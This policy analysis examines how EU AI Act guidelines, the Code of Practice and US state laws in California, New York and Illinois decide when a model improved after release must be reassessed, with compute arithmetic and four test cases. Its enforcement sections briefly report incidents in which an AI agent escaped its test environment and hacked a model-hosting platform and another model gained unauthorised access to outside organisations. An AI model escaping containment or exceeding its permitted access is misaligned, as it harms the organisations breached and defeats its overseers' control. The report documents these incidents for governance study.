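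In an early version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warned that rapid growth in inference compute would "derail" regulation based on training compute. Ord softened this in the revised essay, writing that the growth could "potentially undermine" such measures.

Ord does not conclude in either version that governments should give up thresholds. In the early one, he suggests that a rule might be saved by also covering models with much less pre-training if their developers have trained them to use inference compute well. Such a rule would be more complicated and have less sharp boundaries. But he sees serious problems with adding inference compute itself to the total. Present thresholds identify dangerous objects, whereas the new total would depend on what each user does. The same copy of a model could be below the threshold when its owner drafts letters and above it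 when the owner works on a hard problem.

Using thresholds as a first filter has wide support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and asks policymakers to provide for revising or replacing them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of the debate, finds thresholds useful for identifying models that may be highly capable, but not sufficient for governing them after training. With a low enough threshold and regular revision, a filter should catch most of the models that matter, though it may still miss a small model that somebody runs at great expense.

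### After a model has passed the filter

In all four test cases, the model has already passed the filter and its developer has already examined it, so a better filter would change none of them.

Heim and Koessler's argument about leapfrogging does not help here either. They accept that later improvements can make models more capable in absolute terms, but argue that the ranking of models will stay much the same. Ranking helps in deciding which models to examine, but an assessment has to establish what a model can do, for instance whether it can break into a company's network. If better scaffolding gives every model on the market that ability, all the earlier assessments are out of date even though the ranking is unchanged.

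Research on evaluation supports treating the four cases as reasons to reassess a model. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that a model update or even a revised prompt requires rechecking the parts of an evaluation that depend on it, and that results for an earlier model do not carry over by default. Testers can usually keep the tasks and scoring methods, so a second assessment need not take as much work as the first. For case C, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete configuration that people will use, including its memory, tools and workflows.

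Heim and Koessler would reassess new model families but exempt minor variations, which leaves case B undecided. A 5% update that sounds minor might just make the model more polite, or it might improve its hacking as much as R1's training improved its mathematics, and the total compute would be the same in both cases.

California's legislature tried to draw this line with compute in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold is also 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The updates in cases B and D use a third of that compute, so both thresholds would class them as minor.

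Cases C and D also raise the question of who should do the new assessment. During training, the developer is the obvious choice. Once a model is in use, Ansari distinguishes the roles of the developer, the firm that deploys it, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds scaffolding for it. One company may fill several of these roles, or each may belong to a different one. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the European Union's AI Act attaches its duties for the most advanced AI to "models", while systems and agents built from them are becoming important sources of risk. The product in case C is such a system. Caputo also points out that large pre-training runs simplified regulation by limiting how many companies regulators had to watch. Scaffolding needs no such run, which means that far more firms could cause a gain than regulators now follow.

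Giving the original developer the whole duty would work only if it could see the change, which it often cannot in case C. In case D, it can test the new version if the outside firm used its fine-tuning service. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards trained into the model, so safeguards may need retesting as well as capabilities. Controls on the platform around the model can survive fine-tuning. If the outside firm downloaded the weights and runs the model itself, the original developer has no new version to test and no platform on which to keep those controls.

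## When European Union rules require a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on the "providers" of general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the developers of the most capable models available in Europe. They must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Two documents from July 2025 explain what these duties involve when a model improves after release. The first is a set of guidelines in which the European Commission explains how it interprets the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The second is a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that companies can sign to show that they comply. If a company has signed, the Commission mainly checks whether it keeps the code's commitments.

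### One model for life

The European Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run. Every version that the developer later derives from that run counts as the same model, even if it has a new name. DeepSeek's V3, R1 and their two spring updates came from one pre-training run, so they would count as four versions of one model.

A developer does not have to notify the Commission of each version of a model, but it has to assess and reduce systemic risk for as long as the model exists. The guidelines suggest combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions about the model.

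The broad definition also affects older models. If a model was on the European market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this grace period to the model's whole life. Read literally, this would let a developer release a much stronger version of such a model in late 2026 without yet having to assess it under the Act, because the stronger version still counts as the same model. A company that pre-trained a new model in 2026 would not get this delay.

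### What counts as training compute

The presumption of systemic risk depends on a model's cumulative training compute. With some exceptions, the European Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

| Use of computing power | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
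| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards | No |
| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
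| Training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. The same reasoning should apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts and learns little or nothing from some of them.

The exception for distillation can make a large difference. Suppose a developer pre-trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A much larger model, trained with 3 × 10^26, then uses 5 × 10^23 FLOP to write private training examples, and the small model learns from them in a run of 10^23. The developer counts the pre-training, the writing of the examples and the final run:

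(6 × 10^24) + (5 × 10^23) + (1 × 10^23) = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

The small model stays well below the threshold, although its teacher is 30 times above it.

Inference compute counts toward a model's training compute only if its results become training data. If a developer runs a model for a long time on hard problems and then trains it on the solutions, the compute used to produce those solutions is included in the total. Equally long runs by a customer don't add to the total if the answers aren't used for training.

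### A model that crosses the threshold after release

Suppose a developer has released a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and plans a reinforcement learning update of 2 × 10^24:

(9 × 10^24) + (2 × 10^24) = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's total training compute will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. If it approves the update and reserves the chips on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, even if the total passes the threshold only in April. In the notice, the developer gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. The guidelines tell developers whose first estimate was below the threshold to keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, so that they notice if the total will pass it.

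The permitted error in these estimates is 30%, so the true figure for the first version could have been as high as 1.17 × 10^25, already above the threshold.

It is also debatable whether training after release counts towards a model's cumulative compute. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes cumulative compute as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". On a narrow reading, the count stops when the model is released, so the update in the example adds nothing. The European Commission quotes this recital in its guidelines but still tells developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life.

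The two can be reconciled if "deployment" means the release of each version, since the developer trains the update before releasing it. But this reading fits poorly with the Commission's view that all the versions are one model, which went on sale long ago. The Commission's approach serves the Act's purpose better, because the narrow reading would let a developer release a weak early version and do much of the training afterwards. A company facing a fine could still argue for the narrow reading in court.

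A developer whose model passes the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially. For example, a company might persuade the Commission by showing that its model performs far worse than the leading ones. If an update then closed most of the gap, the company would have to notify the Commission again.

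A model can also fall under these rules without passing 10^25 FLOP. The Act's underlying test is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as the industry advances. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. It could designate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like a much larger one when given enough inference compute. For now, though, developers must notify the Commission only when a model passes a compute threshold, so someone other than the developer would have to identify such a model.

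### Light tests and full assessments

The guidelines call for continuous assessment but leave the details to the code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out two levels of testing in its chapter on safety and security.

Under Measure 1.2, a company runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and has to justify. The points can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, inference compute, or the tools available to the model. A company might, for example, test a model every month and each time it offers customers a much larger token budget. The tests can be automated and need not meet the code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company tests more thoroughly or starts a full assessment.

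In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before the model first goes on the market. Under Measure 7.6, it must repeat the assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined".

The examples in Measure 7.6 include further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute, which are the main ways a released model can improve. A company may also have to reassess if people start using the model in materially different ways, if a serious incident occurs, or if better evaluation methods suggest that the earlier tests were inaccurate. In the last case, a company may have to reassess because the earlier elicitation was weak, even if neither the model nor its surroundings have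 changed.

Measure 7.6 sets no minimum amount of compute, so a small update that makes a model much better at hacking can require a new assessment, while a larger one that only makes it more polite may not. The rule suits reinforcement learning, where a little compute can have a large effect on one skill. But "materially" has no numerical definition, and the company is the first to decide whether a change qualifies.

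If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete the full assessment before making the change available. If it discovers a change that somebody else caused, it has a "reasonable" time to complete it. In both cases, it then has five business days to give its updated report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

Three other commitments try to deal with later gains in advance:

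- Under Measure 7.2, the company's report must state the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting the risks would fail. If the case depends on the model failing a hacking test with 50 million tokens, success at that budget would be an obvious condition to list.
- Under Measure 4.1, the company leaves a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that its tests drew out too little. Davidson and colleagues' safety buffer is similar, and the code does not say how large the margin should be either.
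- An appendix on elicitation asks testers to adjust inference compute, scaffolding and tools, and to use fine-tuning. They should at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, as well as the tools and scaffolding that customers are expected to use.

A company that follows these commitments should need fewer new assessments, because its first will already cover many later changes. If it has tested a model with 100 million tokens per task, raising customers' limit from 1 million to 10 million is unlikely to reveal much new.

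The commitment to allow enough time for evaluation may be the hardest to keep. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, and outside evaluators should also get adequate time. SecureBio examined GPT-6.2 Astra for only 18 calendar days, but even that was longer than DeepSeek's two main reinforcement learning runs for R1. A full assessment can therefore take longer than the training that made it necessary, and a company that releases an update every few weeks would always have an assessment under way.

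Companies do not have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For example, after an update that affects only programming and hacking, a company could rely on its previous biology results if lighter tests showed no change in that area.

### Reports every six months

A company that has signed the code must also give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on any model that is among its most capable on the market. The code (Samwald et al.) exempts a model if its capabilities, behaviour and access to tools and computing power have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through a full assessment.

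One objection to this rule is that a report is due every six months even if nothing has made the model more dangerous, and the staff who write it could be testing a newer model instead. Under the code's own principles, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Six months can also be too long. DeepSeek released four versions of one model in about five months, so a regulator relying only on six-monthly reports could have missed all the updates.

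The exceptions address much of the complaint about unnecessary work, since a company whose model has not changed does not need to report. Companies must already assess deliberate updates before releasing them, so the six-monthly date is more useful for changes that nobody at the company decided on, such as gradual improvements in the scaffolding that customers build. Without a fixed date, such changes might never seem large enough on any one day to justify a new assessment. The fixed date is therefore a sensible addition to the other triggers but a poor replacement for them.

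The exception for similarly safe models is more questionable. A model qualifies only if it scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. Light benchmarks often allow few tokens, and AISI's hacking tests showed that a low limit can hide much of what a model can do. Two models with similar scores on these benchmarks could therefore differ greatly in capability when given more tokens.

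### When another firm changes the model

The rules above apply to the developer. A downstream modifier, meaning a firm that changes somebody else's model, takes on a provider's duties only if its change is significant. The European Commission treats a change as significant when the firm uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is:

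(2 × 10^26) / 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP

The chips for that much training would cost about $47 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The Commission calls this amount of training a "high threshold" and expects most fine-tuning to stay below it.

If a firm passes the limit and the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The firm must then notify the Commission and assess the model. If the original did not pose systemic risk, the firm's duties are lighter and cover only the change it made. For example, it must document the new training data.

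The guidelines set the limit as a fraction of the original compute because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat models of different sizes unequally. Another reason for the limit is that the European Commission believes the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above it will change the risk. But the guidelines contain no calculation showing why the fraction should be a third rather than a tenth or a half.

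A modifier often does not know how much compute went into the original model, because developers rarely publish the figure. If it cannot estimate the figure, it instead uses a third of one of the Commission's general thresholds. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models. In the example above, a firm that does not know the original compute would reach the limit with a twentieth of the compute allowed to a firm that does, so two firms could have different duties after making the same change to the same model.

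The main objection to the one-third rule is that a third is too high. R1 improved greatly on V3 with only about 5% more chip time. For the model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% threshold and California's vetoed bill would both put the limit at 3 × 10^25, less than half the European figure. It is also unclear whether a firm that makes two changes of 20% each must add them together, since the guidelines refer to the compute used for "the modification".

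In the earlier example of a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission if it adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP of training. If an outside firm that knows the original figure adds the same amount, it does not become a provider, because it has used only 22% of the original compute. The developer does not have to count the other firm's training, so nobody has to notify the Commission, even though the resulting model may be identical.

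The best defence of a high limit is that few of the people behind the tens of thousands of modified Llama models could carry out a full assessment. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the limit at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It also calls the one-third figure "indicative", which leaves some room to consider what a modification does. The rule spares small firms duties they could not meet, but a third of the original compute is a poor estimate of when a model becomes significantly more capable. Some proposals would replace the compute limit with a test of capability.

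### The four cases under the European rules

In the four test cases, the model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. This is already above the European threshold, so the developer does not have to give further notice. The table assumes the developer has signed the code.

| Case | Does the developer need a new full assessment? | Deadline | Does the outside firm have a provider's duties? |
|---|---|---|---|
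| A: developer offers ten times the token budget | Yes, if the extra tokens undermine its earlier case for accepting the risks | Before offering it | No outside firm involved |
| B: developer adds a 5% reinforcement learning update | Yes, on the same condition | Before release | No outside firm involved |
| C: outside firm builds better scaffolding | Yes, on the same condition, once the developer has grounds to believe it | A reasonable time | No |
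| D: outside firm fine-tunes the model with 10^25 FLOP | Possibly, once the developer learns of a material change | A reasonable time | Not if it knows or can estimate the original compute |

In Case A, whether the developer needs a new assessment depends on the token budget it tested in the first one. A tenfold increase could undermine the assessment's conclusions if the developer tested only the original budget, but they may still hold if it tested well beyond the new one. The rules are less helpful when the developer keeps its limit and a customer pays for ten times as many attempts, because the developer has made no deliberate change and has to act only when it has grounds to believe that its assessment is out of date.

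In case B, the developer needs to find out what the update does before it can decide whether a full assessment is necessary. The 5% figure does not affect that decision. The lighter tests can show what the update does, provided they cover dangerous skills and allow enough tokens.

The outside firm in case C uses no training compute, so it cannot reach the one-third limit. The Act has separate rules for AI systems built from models, but its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duty to reassess therefore falls on the developer, which may not know about the new scaffolding. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to look for such developments, for example by watching software repositories and public forums. Companies must also give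 outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models. These measures should work for scaffolding like Huang and Yang's, which they published with its code, but will not work for scaffolding that a criminal group keeps secret.

In case D, the answer depends on what the outside firm knows and where it does the training. Its 10^25 FLOP is 5% of the original compute, far below the one-third limit. But if the firm doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the firm has to notify the European Commission and assess the new version. If the firm uses the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer still controls the weights, and the Commission says that such control may be important in deciding who modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, it has the same duties as in case B.

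A firm that downloads a model's weights and knows the original compute has no duty to assess a modification below the limit, and the developer may never see the modified model. The main protection is therefore the original assessment. The Commission's reasoning implies that a developer should be able to foresee the effects of such modifications, and the code lists fine-tuning among its testing methods. A developer planning to release its weights should therefore first test a version fine-tuned for dangerous tasks, because it can't recall downloaded copies.

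### Enforcement since August 2026

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that there were 26 early signatories and that Meta had refused to sign. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, and noted that xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply, and according to the guidelines, the AI Office may ask them for more information, including about changes to their models after release.

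The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), it can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them itself, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how companies must give access to their models and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The Commission can therefore run its own tests if it doubts a company's view that an update was immaterial.

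The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. The requests went to dozens of companies (Boursorama, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

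Incidents during the summer led the Commission to take a sharper tone. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

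Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. The outcome could also affect updates. A company could argue that the Act does not apply to a new version that is still being tested, but that argument is much weaker if the version counts as the same model as the one already on sale, as the Commission's guidelines say. The guidelines' broad definition of a model would then help the Commission supervise the testing of updates, though not of entirely new models.

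The guidelines' counting rules and one-third rule date from July 2025, and the European Commission still referred companies to the guidelines in its press release on the start of enforcement. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as soon as experience, technology or court decisions make this necessary. A recent law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

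Staffing may limit how closely the AI Office can check companies' decisions about their updates. A report by the organisation Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

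## When United States laws require a new assessment

The closest United States equivalents to the European rules are state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which rely mainly on disclosure. A large company decides how to assess its models, publishes its method and results, and risks a fine if it breaks its own published rules. All three laws require a new public report when a company releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but none defines that phrase.

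### How California counts later training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations used for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes later. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the threshold as cumulative.

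A model can therefore come under the law after its release. Suppose a developer has released a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then adds a reinforcement learning update of 2 × 10^25:

(9 × 10^25) + (2 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The developer must publish a report on the updated model no later than the day of its release. Unlike in the European Union, it does not have to tell a regulator beforehand that the total will pass the threshold.

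SB 53 does not fully define how to count computing power, including the power used to generate synthetic training data, which the European guidelines cover in detail. It does not count inference compute, so a smaller model stays outside the law however much compute its users use on each task. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the leading ones, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

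### What a company must publish

A developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, but does not include giving it to someone mainly for evaluation.

Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve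 the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

SB 53 leaves the content of the assessments to the company's "frontier AI framework", a document that every large frontier developer must write, publish and obey. The law sets no minimum token budget for the tests and no date by which a company must repeat them. If a framework allowed the company to rely on an earlier assessment for a modified version of a model, the company could apparently summarise the old results again.

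The framework must also describe how the company determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Suppose one company's criteria cover only updates that use at least 15% of the original training compute, while another's cover any update that raises a major benchmark score by 10 points. An update like the one that turned V3 into R1, with about 5% more chip time, would need a report from the second company but not from the first, and both would be following their published criteria. A company may change its criteria, but it must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

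From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but "substantially modified" is not one of them.

Smaller frontier developers have even less guidance. They must report on substantially modified models but don't need a framework, so they have no published criteria for which models count as substantially modified. The law's civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

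Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the Attorney General must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. An update that a company wrongly classed as minor would be especially hard to detect, because outsiders would see no report and might not know the weights had changed.

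### Disputes over updated models

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused the company of violating SB 53. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that the model had reached this level but that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.

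The dispute was about safeguards, and OpenAI had published a report on the new version. But the dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule that the company wrote itself. A framework that defined "substantially modified" just as ambiguously would cause the same problem, and the company could offer its preferred interpretation after releasing the update.

A disagreement over Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think is closer to case A, in which a developer offers a larger token budget. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting, applied when the model is used, that improves performance on complex problems. According to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a preview of Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC Prize's test and the ordinary model scored 31.1%, but the preview cost 100 times as much.

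thezvi reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google later released an upgraded Deep Think without safety results. After correcting an earlier statement, Google took the position that the upgrade's greater capability did not trigger the requirements of its own safety framework. Under SB 53, however, Google owed a transparency report if the upgrade was a substantially modified version, even if its framework required no new assessment.

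In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) consider how California should implement the law. They describe its approach as trusting companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. They argue that early decisions, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The level of detail matters a great deal for updates, because the Attorney General can hardly enforce a criterion that the company has left vague.

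Singer and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but a rise in capability alone does not count as one, and most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers limited some of the categories to actual harm while revising the bill.

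OpenAI once opposed California's AI law but now wants stricter rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The hack by OpenAI's escaped agents fell outside the state's reporting rules, and the company disclosed it voluntarily.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the original had no equivalent of California's transparency report. The amendment added one, so New York, like California, will require a report on each substantially modified version of a model.

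The amendment also narrowed the law. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no such rule. The original rule would have covered a developer that spends $6 million on distilling a frontier model, but $6 million buys far less than 10^26 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. Distillation can greatly improve an existing model, so the amendment removed a useful way to cover gains that the compute total doesn't capture.

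New York has an advantage over California in dealing with updates because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use this power to clarify when a model counts as substantially modified. New York's law also requires a company's framework to describe its approach "in detail", a phrase that California's law does not include.

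Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the House had passed it by 110 votes to none. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute count and the same undefined phrase. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. During 2027, large developers must therefore report on substantially modified models in Illinois before the state requires them to explain which models they count as substantially modified. The gap should matter little in practice, since California already requires these companies to have a framework.

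The table shows what each duty applies to and when a company must repeat it.

| Duty | States | Applies to | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | All three | A version of a model | For each new or substantially modified version |
| Framework | All three | A large company | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Summary of assessed risks from internal use | All three | A large company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
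| Disclosure statement | New York, Illinois | A large company | Every two years in New York, every year in Illinois, or sooner after certain changes |
| Independent audit | Illinois | A large company | Every year from 2028 |

New York's disclosure statement would not reveal that a model had become more capable, because it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The summaries of risks from internal use are more likely to reveal an update, because a developer may use an updated model for months before releasing it. However, a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and the summaries are confidential.

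### What an annual audit can catch

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

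Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these audits "safety audits of frontier AI models". The law gives auditors a narrower task. They must examine the company's compliance and internal controls but do not have to test a model.

Suppose a company releases six updates in a year and publishes transparency reports on two. An auditor can compare the other four with the company's criteria for a substantial modification, and may find that staff misapplied the criteria or never checked. Outsiders in California cannot make this comparison. But if the criteria are weak and the company followed them, the auditor can find full compliance even though one of the four updates made the model much better at hacking.

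Audits also come late. If updates are spread evenly over the year, the average wait for the next audit is six months, long enough for several more releases. An audit can discourage a company from misclassifying updates, but it cannot replace a test before release. It also will not reveal gains from outside scaffolding unless the company's framework requires the company to look for them.

### The four cases under SB 53

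The answers below assume that the original developer is a large frontier developer.

| Case | Does SB 53 require a new transparency report? |
|---|---|
| A: developer offers ten times the token budget | Probably not, unless its framework treats this as a substantial modification |
| B: developer adds a 5% reinforcement learning update | Yes, if the update is a substantial modification, which depends first on the framework |
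| C: outside firm builds better scaffolding | No |
| D: outside firm fine-tunes the model with 10^25 FLOP | Probably not from the outside firm; unclear for the developer if it hosts the new version |

The more natural reading of SB 53 is that case A does not create a modified version of the model, because the weights stay the same and the modifications the law names are kinds of training. A company could rely on this reading in its framework. One could argue that a much larger token budget does create a modified version, because the law defines an AI model broadly as a "system" that generates outputs from inputs.

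The update in case B clearly counts towards training compute, but the new total of 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP does not affect the model's status because the model was already above the threshold. The need for a new assessment depends on whether the modification is substantial. The company's criteria are the starting point for deciding this, but SB 53 does not make them conclusive, and a court might reject criteria that exempted an obviously large gain in capability.

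In case C, the outside firm has not trained a model, and the developer has not released a new version. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law the same way, concluding that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The original assessment is again the best protection. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so the developer should consider foreseeable scaffolding when it first assesses the model.

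Case D is the hardest because SB 53 can be read in two ways. A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the law's threshold. On the narrow reading, the firm must have used that much itself. It used only 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, so the law does not cover it. On the broad reading, the original training run also counts toward the firm's total, because the law's compute count includes it. The total is then 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the firm is a frontier developer.

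JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate cumulative compute. That advice is cautious, but it does not settle whether a company must include compute that someone else used. The narrow reading, which counts only the company's own compute, fits the words "has used" better. It also fits the legislature's aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, because the broad reading would make anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model on a single chip a frontier developer.

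Under the narrow reading, however, if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another continues training it with the same amount, neither has used enough to be covered, even though the model's training took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in total. New York's definition has the same wording. Illinois's definition omits the words "has used, or intends to use" and refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold, which makes the broad reading slightly easier to support.

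Even the broad reading would make little difference in case D if the outside firm had less than $500 million in revenue. The firm would have to publish the basic facts about its version but not a risk assessment, and California could not fine it for failing to publish those facts.

Whether the original developer must report on a fine-tuned version depends on where the fine-tuning takes place. If the firm downloaded the weights, the developer does not deploy the modified version and does not have to report on it. If the developer hosts the version on its own fine-tuning service, it arguably makes a modified model available to a third party, which is how SB 53 defines deployment. The law is unclear on whether a version made for one customer counts as deployed.

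### Federal testing and outside auditors

The federal arrangements of 2026 are formally voluntary. An executive order in June called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has gone further in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government can therefore act against a model already in use, but this is not a rule about when to test it again.

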